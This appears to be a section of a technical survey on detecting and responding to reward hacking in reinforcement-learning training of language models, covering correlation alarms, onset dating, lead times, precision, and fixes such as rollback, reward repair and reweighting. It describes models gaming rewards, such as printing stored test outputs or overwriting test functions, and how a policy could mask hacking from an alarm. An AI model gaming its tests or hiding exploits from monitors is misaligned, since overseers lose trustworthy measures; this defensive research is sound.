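In the running example, the alarm goes off at step 140, when about 6% of the programs print stored outputs. The company would have almost no warning if half of all programs did so ten steps later, but enough if the trick took another hundred steps to spread that far. A test of the alarm therefore has to measure its lead time, the number of training steps between the alarm and the onset of hacking. A negative lead time means the alarm went off after hacking had already taken hold.

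No published study appears to have tested an alarm based on correlations between reward terms. But several studies have identified when reward hacking began, and one has measured how far in advance a different signal warned of it.

### Dating the onset

Researchers date the onset of hacking by different rules. *SimHack* uses the first step at which at least half of the rollouts contain hacking. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, use the first checkpoint at which at least a quarter do, provided the next evaluation confirms it.

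CHERRL, the test environment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, uses a more elaborate rule to date the onset of reward hacking. Its reward is the sum of a clean score from a language-model judge and a bonus of 0.5 that a second judge gives to any answer with a planted feature, such as self-praise. At each training step, the researchers measure the average gap between the total and the clean score, and how common the feature is among answers with a total of at least 0.99. They smooth both series over five steps and find the first step at which both reach their thresholds. They do this for 12 pairs of thresholds, combining three for the gap with four for the feature. The most common step is taken as the onset, and the earliest and latest give a range.

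With a bonus of 0.5, the middle gap threshold of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earn the bonus. To see how much the choice of rule matters, suppose that after step 140 the odds of a program using the trick grow by 8% per step:

| Share of rollouts hacking at onset | Onset | Lead of an alarm at step 140 | Lead of an alarm at step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Step 158 | 18 | −2 |
| 25% | Step 162 | 22 | 2 |
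| 50% | Step 176 | 36 | 16 |

The alarm at step 160 is late under one onset rule and 16 steps early under another. A lead time means little unless the onset rule is stated, and a study should report lead times under several rules.

### How much hacking it takes to move a correlation

A trick can't affect the correlation between two reward terms until some rollouts use it. A correlation alarm can still come before onset, because every rule above places onset at the point where a substantial share of rollouts use the trick. How much earlier the alarm can come depends on the trick.

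Suppose the six early programs in the running example stay equally common while a growing share of rollouts use a trick that passes every test. The table compares a very short trick (brevity score 0.9) with one of average length (brevity score 0.5).

| Share using the trick | Tests–brevity correlation, short trick | Tests–brevity correlation, average-length trick |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.83 | −0.83 |
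| 2% | −0.69 | −0.81 |
| 5% | −0.52 | −0.78 |
| 25% | +0.08 | −0.65 |
| 50% | +0.38 | −0.55 |

With the settings of the alarm rule and a standard error of 0.06, the alarm needs a change of about 0.30 on Fisher's scale. The short trick causes this at a share of about 2%, and the average-length trick at about 13%. (Both figures assume that the reference window contains no hacking. The first is probably optimistic, because a correlation that depends on a few unusual rollouts has a larger standard error.)

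If the odds grow by 8% per step, the short trick takes about 51 steps to go from 2% to half of all rollouts, while the average-length trick takes about 25 steps to get there from 13%. Averaging over ten steps and checking every ten steps would delay the alarm by 10 to 15 steps. It is therefore possible that the alarm would come early enough to be useful for the short trick, but doubtful for the average-length one.

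If 2% of rollouts used the trick, the average test score would rise by only 0.008, which nobody would notice in a run that was already improving. This is the best argument for watching correlations, but it rests on a calculation using invented programs.

### Six dated onsets

The CHERRL team trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on two datasets, one of instructions and one of health questions. They planted four features in turn in each, which made eight runs. Hacking took hold in six of them:

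| Dataset | Planted feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| Health | Reassuring tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |

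The odds ratio is the odds of the feature among answers with a clean score above 0.5, divided by its odds among the rest. A value below 1 means that good answers contain the feature less often. The higher the ratio was early on, the sooner hacking tended to begin. Since the clean score and the bonus are separate reward terms, this is the closest published evidence to showing that the association between two terms can warn of hacking.

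The covariance law suggests why. The bonus's covariance with the total is its covariance with the clean score plus half its own variance. While the feature is rare, that variance is small, so whether the feature spreads depends mostly on the covariance with the clean score.

The evidence is thin, though. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, and six pairs of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 6% of the time. The pattern also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but the features differ in other ways too. The ratio is a baseline measured before hacking began, so the result supports measuring associations early in training but is not evidence that a sudden change in an association gives warning.

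The format run would be hard for an alarm with a moving reference window to catch, because the feature spread slowly. The share of answers with the feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. In the other five runs, use of the feature grew by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. The spread was probably slower in the format run because the format was difficult for Qwen3-4B. When asked for it directly, the model produced it in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

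#### A detector that reads finished logs

The team also built a detector, a language-model agent that searches a run's log for the onset of a shortcut. It has access to the prompts, answers, total scores and scoring criteria, but not the separate reward terms. It compares early and late answers to guess what the shortcut is, then narrows down when it began to spread.

The best version's estimates of the six onsets were off by 120 steps in total, 82 of them in the format run. Four estimates fell within the ranges, and the other two were five and six steps early. General coding agents with the same logs were off by 198 to 420 steps in total. A simpler monitor, which read the model's reasoning at 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alert in three of the six runs, and giving it the scores didn't help.

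The agent had the complete log, including everything after the onset, so an early date here does not count as a warning. To measure lead time, someone would have to cut each log off at successive steps and ask the agent again. The comparison also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because all six of its runs contain hacking.

CHERRL would suit a test of correlation alarms if its clean score were split into several terms and the bonus were added to one of them, so that the bonus reached the alarm only as part of that term. Without this change, the gap in CHERRL's onset rule is exactly 0.5 times the share of answers that earn the bonus. An alarm on the bonus's average would therefore almost reproduce the onset rule, and with a slightly lower threshold it would usually go off before the onset. That would be a less fair test, because in a real run nobody has a reward term that measures the exploit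 directly.

### Onset varies between identical runs

The CHERRL dates come from single runs, and *SimHack* shows how much a repeat could differ. It covers 325 training runs on programming problems, with two loopholes and 33 recipes, each a combination of starting policy, prompt order and settings such as the learning rate. Some policies that hacked more often before training reached onset later than policies that rarely hacked. Onset came earlier with more rollouts per prompt, and also when training moved from easy prompts to hard ones.

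The work is mainly meant to forecast the onset with a simulator before training starts. For eight new recipes, the simulator's forecast of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of the same recipe as the forecast gave an error of 23.5%, partly because the target was the median of only five other runs and so was noisy itself. Even so, for a median onset at step 90, 23.5% is about 21 steps, as long as some of the lead times that a test would try to measure.

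An alarm should also be compared with one that goes off at a fixed step, chosen from when hacking usually starts. In a coding environment where Qwen3-4B could overwrite the function that tested its programs, hacking appeared after about 80 to 100 steps. An alarm set to go off at step 60 of every run would have had a lead of 20 to 40 steps there without using any data from the run, but it would also go off in every run without a loophole. An alarm therefore can't be judged by its lead time without its false-alarm rate.

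This timing leaves the alarm rule few chances to test, because it first tests at step 50 and then every ten steps. It would run three tests before step 80 and five before step 100, but only two before the onset at step 68 in CHERRL's earliest case.

### A signal with a measured lead

Beigi and colleagues measured the lead time of a signal based on a model's answers to questions rather than on correlations. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that pass the incomplete tests but fail the full ones, and asked whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it got past them. Two other language models graded the answers. The signal is the share of programs for which the coding model did well on all three questions.

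On average across runs, the signal crossed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before onset near step 164. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive and found that the signal also crossed nearby thresholds before onset. A threshold fixed before the run could still have given a shorter lead.

They also checked whether the signal added anything to the hack rate itself, which is a test that a correlation alarm would need to pass too. They sorted 200 checkpoints from before onset by current hack rate and by signal, then looked at the hack rate 20 steps later:

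| Signal | Hack rate now under 5% | Hack rate now 5–15% | Hack rate now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

A model that rarely hacked but had a high signal later hacked more than a model that already hacked in 15–30% of rollouts but had a low signal. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so 200 of them carry less information than 200 runs would. The pattern is still much better evidence than two curves that both rise during training.

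Another experiment shows that it can be hard to say whether an alarm is false, because a signal that no longer matches the model's behavior may still indicate that the model could quickly resume hacking. At around step 180, the researchers switched a copy of the model to a reward based on the full tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the signal stayed at about 0.73. An alarm set at 0.35 would have stayed on through 80 steps of almost honest behavior. When the researchers restored the old reward, hacking returned to the onset level in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

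### Precision when hacking is rare

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report the kind of figures that can make an alarm look better than it is. They applied six combined detectors to games, simulated robots and navigation tasks. Experts labeled 2,156 episodes, of which 21.3% contained hacking. The detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking episodes (recall), and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged contained hacking (precision).

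One of the six detectors tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over 50 time steps and flags when it falls more than 0.5 below the expected value. Without this detector, precision drops to 73.4% and recall to 78.5%. But it needs the true reward at every time step, and it doesn't compare reward terms with each other.

The detectors also flagged hacking late, an average of 8.7 to 15.2 episodes after it began, depending on the experiment. In 24% of cases hacking spread within 10 to 20 episodes, so it could be complete before the detectors flagged it. In another 67% it developed over more than 200 episodes, which leaves more time to respond. The delays are hard to check because the paper's episode counts appear inconsistent. With ten seeds for every combination of 15 environments and five algorithms, the study's 15,247 episodes come to about 20 per run, yet the paper places most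 onsets between episodes 200 and 800.

All of these figures come from the paper's first version. The January 2026 revision, retitled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, also covers language models and introduces a new method, the Evaluator Stress Test.

The precision of 78.4% depends on hacking being common. Out of 1,000 episodes, 213 contain hacking and the detectors catch 174 of them. For a precision of 78.4%, they must also flag about 48 of the 787 clean episodes, a false-alarm rate of 6.1%. Now suppose an alarm for whole training runs had the same recall and false-alarm rate:

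| Runs that hack, out of 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 | 174 | 48 | 78% |
| 50 | 41 | 58 | 41% |
| 10 | 8 | 60 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 61 | 1.3% |

If the policy hacks its reward in one run in a hundred, seven out of eight alarms are false, even though the alarm's recall and false-alarm rate haven't changed. With 80% recall, reaching 80% precision at that base rate would require a false-alarm rate of no more than 0.2% for the whole run, across all its tests.

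Comparing detectors at one fixed false-alarm rate avoids some of this confusion. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026), a small classifier and a language-model judge had almost the same AUC (0.947 and 0.951) on records of agents using a computer terminal. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the classifier caught 83% of the hacks and the judge 71%. The records covered single attempts rather than training runs, but reporting detection at a fixed false-alarm rate would also suit a test of training alarms.

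### The missing experiment

A convincing test would compare runs that have a loophole with runs that don't. The coding setup of the running example would work, with tests, format and brevity as the reward terms and a set of hidden tests that never affects training. The procedure could be as follows:

1. Train 60 runs with no loophole, using several recipes and seeds. For each alarm, record the highest score it reaches in each run, and set its threshold so that it would have gone off in three of the 60.
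2. Fix the pairs of terms, the windows and the thresholds, and publish them.
3. Train 60 new runs without a loophole and 60 with one, using recipes that played no part in step 1.
4. Date each onset with the hidden tests, once for each of several shares of hacking rollouts, such as 5%, 25% and 50%.
5. Report the false-alarm rate in the new clean runs and the lead time in the others. Count a run in which the alarm never goes off as a miss instead of leaving it out.

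The 60 runs with a loophole should include tricks that affect the correlations in different ways. Twenty runs could allow a very short trick, and another 20 a trick of ordinary length. The last 20 could have a flaw that raises two terms in every rollout, which a correlation alarm should fail to detect. If the alarm seemed to catch it, something else in the setup would be setting it off.

Each rival alarm should get the same data, the same calibration and the same false-alarm rate. Useful rivals are:

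- the average of each reward term and of the total score
- the average length of the answers
- the gap between the visible tests and the hidden ones
- a fixed date, such as step 60
- a reader who checks 30 random rollouts every ten steps

The hidden-test gap needs to be measured on a realistic number of rollouts. If the team could run hidden tests on every rollout, it would see the hacking directly and have little use for a correlation. Forty rollouts every ten steps would be closer to what the company's reviewers can manage. Training loss is probably too weak a signal to include, since *EvalStop* notes that it keeps falling while a model hacks. *EvalStop* instead proposes using held-out evaluation scores to decide when a shared training platform should stop a job.

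Having a person read sampled rollouts may be the hardest alternative for a correlation alarm to beat. If 5% of rollouts contain a hack, a random sample of 30 includes at least one of them 79% of the time. At 2%, the chance is 45%. If the reader recognizes the exploit, the alarm isn't much use unless it goes off when only a few percent of rollouts contain it. By the calculation above, that would happen only with the short trick.

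An alarm can also be early by luck. If one went off at step 50, when no rollout hacks yet, and hacking happened to begin at step 90, it would get credit for a 40-step lead. The team should log the share of rollouts that hack when each alarm goes off, and compare early alarms with those in clean runs at the same steps. It should also repeat the check by Beigi and colleagues and test whether, among runs that look alike on the rivals, those with a larger change in correlation go on to hack more.

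The best way to compare two alarms is by the difference in their lead times within each run, because the onset is the same for both and variation in onset between runs cancels out. Estimating the false-alarm rate is harder. Three alarms in 60 clean runs are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 14%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a team would need 299 clean runs with no alarms.

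The 325 runs behind *SimHack* took about 9,000 GPU-hours, or about 28 each. At that rate, the 180 runs proposed here would take about 5,000 GPU-hours, and 299 clean runs would take more than 8,000. Replaying existing logs first would take less compute. The CHERRL code is public and tracks the two terms separately. The SimHack team plans to release its step-by-step records, from which others could recompute length and format for each rollout. A test would still need clean runs for comparison. If the correlation never moved before the average did in a replay, that would be a good reason not to do the 180 runs.

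## Responding when an alarm fires

At step 140 of the running example, the company knows that roughly 6% of its programs print stored outputs. It could respond in ways that range from pausing the run for an hour to permanently changing the training algorithm. Nobody appears to have tested any of these as a response to a correlation alarm. Most of the evidence comes from methods that run from the first training step, and most of it concerns a term's covariance with the training signal or the correlation between a proxy and the true reward. Two studies concern correlations between reward terms. Olaleye and colleagues tracked the correlation through training, and an older study of dialogue models inferred its influence from a fitted surface.

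### Pausing to inspect

The mildest response is to save the policy and optimizer state, pause training, and run the checks for harmless drift. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that a team with enough resources could occasionally pause training to query human evaluators or another AI model.

Idle hardware is expensive, so the company could instead save a copy of the policy and let the run continue during the review. If the odds of a program using the trick grow by 8% per step, ten more steps raise the share of programs using it from 6% to about 12%. The saved copy doesn't change, so if the company goes back to it, it loses only the compute for those ten steps. Letting the run continue is a bad idea if the policy's actions can affect anything outside a sandbox.

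The main risk is that the team starts dismissing alarms without reading them. This may happen soon if reward hacking is rare, because most alarms will then be false.

Ending the run is awkward when the reward has several terms. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that different terms stop being useful at different points. Stopping when the first term fails leaves the others undertrained.

### Returning to a checkpoint

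If the policy has become worse, the company can go back to an earlier version. Lu and Jiang's experiments give some idea of how much accuracy this could recover. They trained a small model on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with equal weights on accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Accuracy peaked at 0.507 and ended at 0.358, averaged over three runs. None of the weighting methods they tried on that model ended with accuracy as high as that peak.

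Part of that gap is luck, because the peak is the best of many noisy evaluations. In a similar set of runs, accuracy averaged 0.465 over steps 20 to 40, around its peak, and ended at 0.359. Using the earlier policy would therefore realistically gain closer to 0.11 in accuracy than 0.15, and it would be worse on clarity and conciseness, which kept improving after accuracy peaked.

Sometimes there is no good checkpoint to return to. In Lu and Jiang's coding task, the pass rate was highest at the first evaluation, so the best checkpoint for that term was essentially the untrained model.

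The company also has to go back further than the alarm indicates. Working backwards from 6% at step 140, the trick's share was about 1.4% at step 120, when the correlation began to change quickly, and about 0.14% at step 90, or less than one program in a batch of 512. With the same reward, restarting from step 120 gains about 20 steps. Restarting from step 90 gains about 50, though random variation between runs could easily make that longer or shorter. Either way, the trick still increases the reward, so the company should change the reward before it restarts.

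### Repairing or merging terms

The trick works because the test inputs never change. If the company draws new inputs at every step, a program that prints stored outputs fails the tests. With a brevity score of 0.9, it then earns 0.65 instead of 1.65, less than any of the six honest programs.

This is the usual way to fix a reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe the loop: a designer writes a reward, trains a policy, watches what it does and edits the reward by hand. They consider this slow and dependent on expertise that many designers lack, so they automate the editing:

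repaired reward = original reward + learned correction

People compare rollouts from the current policy with rollouts from a reference policy, and a neural network learns a correction to the original reward from their preferences. Training keeps the correction near zero for both rollouts when the original reward ranks the pair correctly. If the ranking is wrong, training keeps the correction near zero only for the preferred rollout, so the network mostly learns to lower the reward of the other one.

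For example, program A from the running example earns 1.35 and a short program with stored outputs earns 1.65. The method models the probability that a person prefers A as 1 / (1 + exp(−difference in reward)), which is 43% here. If reviewers consistently prefer A, the network could raise A's reward or lower the other program's. Lowering the other program's reward by 1.65 raises the predicted preference for A to 79% and does not change the reward for honest programs.

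The method matched or outperformed every alternative that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried on a set of simulators built to study reward hacking, and it needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The experiments tested a whole proxy reward rather than its separate terms, and did not involve an alarm. The method can correct only what people notice when comparing rollouts, and a policy might learn to exploit the correction network too. Retraining an existing verifier on recent rollouts is riskier, since it damaged working verifiers in Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments.

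Olaleye and colleagues recommend merging two terms that have become nearly identical if the training algorithm would otherwise decorrelate them. Merging also makes sense under a plain weighted sum, where two copies of a term with weights of 0.5 and 0.3 act like one term with a weight of 0.8, which may be more than the designers wanted. But if the terms have become correlated because the policy found one trick that raises both scores, merging them removes the evidence of the trick without stopping the policy from using it. The company should therefore keep logging both scores even if it trains on only one.

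### Changing the weights

Changing the reward weights cannot fix every problem. The short program with stored outputs scores at least as high as each of the six honest programs on tests, format and brevity, so no set of positive weights can put an honest program ahead of it.

Weights are more useful when training sacrifices one term for the others. Lu and Jiang built a controller for this, called COVER (covariance-floor enforced reweighting). Its starting point is the covariance law, by which a term tends to rise if it covaries positively with the training signal. At each step, COVER does the following for every term:

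1. Compute the within-prompt covariance between the term and the weight that the update gives each rollout, which is roughly its advantage after clipping.
2. Average this over the prompts in the batch and smooth it over steps.
3. Subtract the smoothed covariance from a target, and call the result the shortfall. If it is negative, set it to zero.
4. Multiply the term's weight by exp(rate × shortfall).

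The shortfall is never negative, so weights can only rise. With a rate of 0.1 and a shortfall of 0.1, a weight would grow by 1% per step and double in about 70 steps. A target above zero lets COVER act before the covariance turns negative.

Lu and Jiang varied the target for accuracy on MATH-500. The "drop" is the peak accuracy minus the final accuracy:

| Target | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Drop | Final length (tokens) |
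|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 189 |

The covariance normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16, and targets in that range did not help. The targets that helped were 0.20 and above, which the covariance never reached, so the controller raised the weight on accuracy at every step. The best setting therefore worked as a schedule of steadily rising weight rather than a response to a warning. Lu and Jiang did not compare this setting with a schedule that ignores the covariance, or with a fixed weight of 74%. Training on accuracy alone ended at 0.535, which suggests that much of the benefit comes simply from giving accuracy more weight.

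The result for 0.40 is probably also partly due to luck, since there were six targets to choose from and three runs per setting. In another comparison in the same paper, COVER ended at 0.353 and fixed weights at 0.359.

In a single run of each method on the coding task, the pass rate fell by 0.090 with COVER and by 0.141 without it. The pass rate's share of the weight rose from 50% to 63%, and the conciseness score ended at 0.720 instead of 0.864.

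COVER adjusted the weights too slowly for the summarization task. Coverage of the reference summary lost almost half its value in the first ten steps, while COVER raised its share of the weight only from 33% to 35%. Coverage ended at 0.053, compared with 0.054 under fixed weights. On a model with seven billion parameters, a target of 0.10 raised the final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but a target of 0.20 left it at 0.276. The best target may therefore differ between models.

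A low covariance can also mean that a reward term has no room left to improve. On the safety task, harmlessness was almost perfect before training, but COVER still raised its weight at every step, until it made up 71% of the total weight. This did no visible harm there, but it shows why a controller needs the same saturation check that an alarm does.

COVER may strengthen the wrong term when a policy is gaming its reward. If the policy were exploiting the tests while the test term's covariance with the update was below target, the controller would increase the reward for passing them.

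### Capping each term

Moskovitz and colleagues instead stop optimizing a term once it no longer tracks quality. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of a dialogue. One reward term compared the wording of the line with a reference reply, and the other checked whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used the average of several other automatic metrics as a stand-in for the true reward.

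In runs that trained on either term alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. The term's value at the turning point is called its proxy point. A smooth surface was then fitted to the evaluation scores from these runs as a function of both terms. The surface's highest point was at a different pair of values from the two proxy points found separately.

They conclude from this that correlation between terms significantly influences proxy points. The evidence is weak, because they did not vary the correlation and the highest point comes from the fitted surface, not an actual run. That point could also differ because the evaluation score depends on the two terms in combination, even if the terms were uncorrelated. However, the joint thresholds did work better than the separate ones when the researchers used them in training.

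The training method gives each term an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. In the most successful version, the objective is to keep the policy close to the original model while holding each term at its threshold. A term's weight rises when the term is below its threshold and falls when it is above. The weight can become negative, so that training pushes the term back down.

This version had a slightly higher final evaluation score than one that only required each term to reach its threshold, and both did better than ordinary PPO. Setting the thresholds 10% too low made performance level off early, and setting them 10% too high let the policy overoptimize. The method also held up better than PPO when training lasted three times as long. But finding the thresholds took ten earlier runs. A variant that searches for them during a single run also did well, although the range of workable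 thresholds was small enough that its first guesses may already have included a good one. Every version needs some access to the true reward.

Later work has not settled the claim about correlation. Olaleye and colleagues cite it as a finding but do not test it. Lu and Jiang tested a related Lagrangian method that sets minimum values for some terms. On MATH-500 it kept slightly more accuracy than COVER, but its answers were three to four times as long. On an instruction-following task it had the best score for following constraints, but its conciseness was 0.582, below the required minimum of 0.85.

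Capping the average test score would do little to prevent stored outputs. Suppose honest programs average 0.6 and the cap is 0.7. The policy could reach the cap by using stored outputs, which score 1.0, in 25% of its programs. It would then have no reason to improve the honest 75%.

### Staying close to the starting policy

Regularization makes every departure from a trusted policy costly, whichever term motivates it. The common version subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize the square root of the chi-squared divergence, χ², which reacts more strongly when rare behavior becomes common:

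| Change in a behavior's share | KL divergence | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 1% to 50% | 1.61 | 24.3 |

The change from 1% to 50% has about 11 times the KL divergence of the other change, but about 73 times the χ². A χ² penalty therefore heavily penalizes adopting behavior that the starting policy almost never produces, whether that behavior is a trick or a good new solution.

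Laidlaw and colleagues set the size of the penalty to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. The penalty is therefore about twice as strong at r = 0.5 as at r = 0.9.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask what the true reward could be at worst. They consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible against the least favorable one. With both rewards in units of their standard deviations under the base policy, the problem has a short solution:

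worst-case gain = r × gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − gain²)

Here "gain" is the improvement in the proxy. A policy must move away from the base policy to improve the proxy, and χ² is always at least gain². The formula therefore penalizes only the movement that did not contribute to the gain.

If r = 0.9, the gain is 1 and χ² = 2, the worst-case gain is 0.9 − 0.44 × 1 = 0.46, while Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees only 0.43. The new formula describes the worst case more accurately, but both figures reach zero at the same χ², about 5.3, so it does not let a policy move any further before the guarantee runs out.

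In five simulated environments, including traffic control and a chatbot, the new method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. This is partly expected, since the new method trains directly on the worst case. Its true reward was competitive.

Some of the difference came from how each method measures distance. Both estimate it with a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behavior apart. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original method trained this network too little, so the policy still drifted into situations the base policy never visits. Training the network longer made the original method more robust too.

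Choosing r is hard in practice because nobody can measure the correlation with an unobserved true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing. A team could estimate r from reviewers' grades of the starting policy's rollouts. The correlation between two reward terms is no substitute, because a flaw that both terms share can keep it high.

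A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and finds the weights under which the policy performs worst. An engineer can read these weights to see which features the training reward fails to protect. This version lost much of its advantage when the true reward included features outside the known set.

### Decorrelating terms automatically

A trainer could measure the correlation at every step and cancel its effect instead of waiting for an alarm. Olaleye and colleagues, who were concerned about double counting, tried this with whitening, a transformation that turns correlated quantities into uncorrelated ones with equal variance. If accuracy has a weight of 1, format has a weight of 0.3 and their correlation is 0.98, the covariance between the standardized format term and the weighted sum is 0.3 + 0.98 = 1.28. Format therefore moves with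 the training signal far more closely than its weight suggests.

For two standardized terms, whitening works on their sum and their difference. The variance of the sum is proportional to 1 + ρ and that of the difference to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Whitening divides each by its standard deviation. When the terms are nearly identical, their difference is tiny, so dividing by its standard deviation magnifies it enormously. If the weights are a for the heavier term and b for the lighter one, the weights after whitening are

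heavier term: (a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) + (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

lighter term: (a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

The lighter term's weight becomes negative when the second fraction exceeds the first. Squaring both and rearranging gives the condition

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²)

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the limit is 0.6 / 1.09 = 0.55:

| Correlation | Weight on accuracy | Weight on format |
|---|---|---|
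| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.27 | −0.30 |
| 0.98 | 2.94 | −2.01 |

Equal weights are safe, because the limit is then 1.

In Olaleye and colleagues' mathematics run, the correlation was about 0.98 at step 10. The average rewards at that step are enough to work out what each kind of answer earned, before a final rescaling that does not change the order:

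| Answer | Share of answers | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 66.6% | +0.6 |
| Correct, wrong format | 0.9% | +4.9 |
| Wrong | 32.5% | −1.4 |

A correct answer earned about eight times as much in the wrong format as in the right one. Such answers were also easy to write, because the accuracy check accepted the last number in the text if it found no boxed answer. This explains why the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, which lowered the correlation from about 0.98 to 0.19. Accuracy ended at 0.81, compared with 0.86 under GDPO.

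By step 50, the correlation in new batches was low enough to give format a small positive weight again. But the smoothed estimate, a slow moving average, was still above the limit, so the algorithm kept penalizing the correct format.

Near-duplicate terms did not always cause a collapse. In the tool-calling runs with three and four terms, the estimated correlation between format and length at times reached 1.00. The length reward varied little among rollouts that passed the gate, so the policy could gain little by reversing it. Olaleye and colleagues also calculated an index of how strongly whitening reverses a term. The index was 0.69 in the run that collapsed and 0.82 to 1.01 in a worst-case estimate for the healthy runs, so it could not have identified the bad run on its own.

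Two safeguards have been proposed without being tested. One replaces negative weights with zero, so that training ignores the format instead of penalizing it. The other switches whitening off when the average of a reversed term keeps falling. The same proposal advises against whitening a safety term unless its weight cannot become negative, since a lightly weighted safety term could be reversed as the format reward was.

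### How feedback spoils the diagnostic

The whitening run contained a feedback loop in which the correlation set the weight on the format term, the weight changed how the policy formatted its answers, and those answers changed the correlation. Under GDPO the same two terms became identical, so an engineer who saw them become less correlated in the whitening run would have learned more about the algorithm than about whether the policy was gaming a term.

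Estimating the correlation faster would not remove the loop. As soon as the correlation fell below 0.55, format would regain a positive weight and the policy would start using the format again. The correlation would then rise until the weight turned negative. The correlation might end up hovering around 0.55, a value that comes from the designers' weights.

A controller that works well can hide a problem completely. Suppose that, in the early batch of the running example, a controller raises brevity's weight to 1.25, which brings brevity's negative covariance with the total score up to zero. The covariance chart now looks healthy, but the policy is still writing the same programs, and only the change in weight reveals the problem. A team that uses a controller should therefore chart the weights and also compute each covariance with the original weights.

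Rewarding the policy for keeping a correlation near its baseline would make the problem worse. If short programs that return stored test outputs had raised the correlation between the test and brevity rewards, the policy could lower it again by writing some short programs that fail. The alarm would not fire, but the policy would still be gaming the tests and would also be writing bad programs.

Even a manual response makes the old baseline obsolete, because new weights or a repaired term change what the policy learns next. If the company restarts from step 90 with fresh test inputs, it cannot compare new test scores with the logged ones, but it can run the saved programs from steps 51 to 90 on fresh inputs and use those scores as the reference window. The alarm could then test again after ten new steps instead of 50. A surviving trick would need only about 50 steps to grow from 0.14% of programs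 back to 6%.
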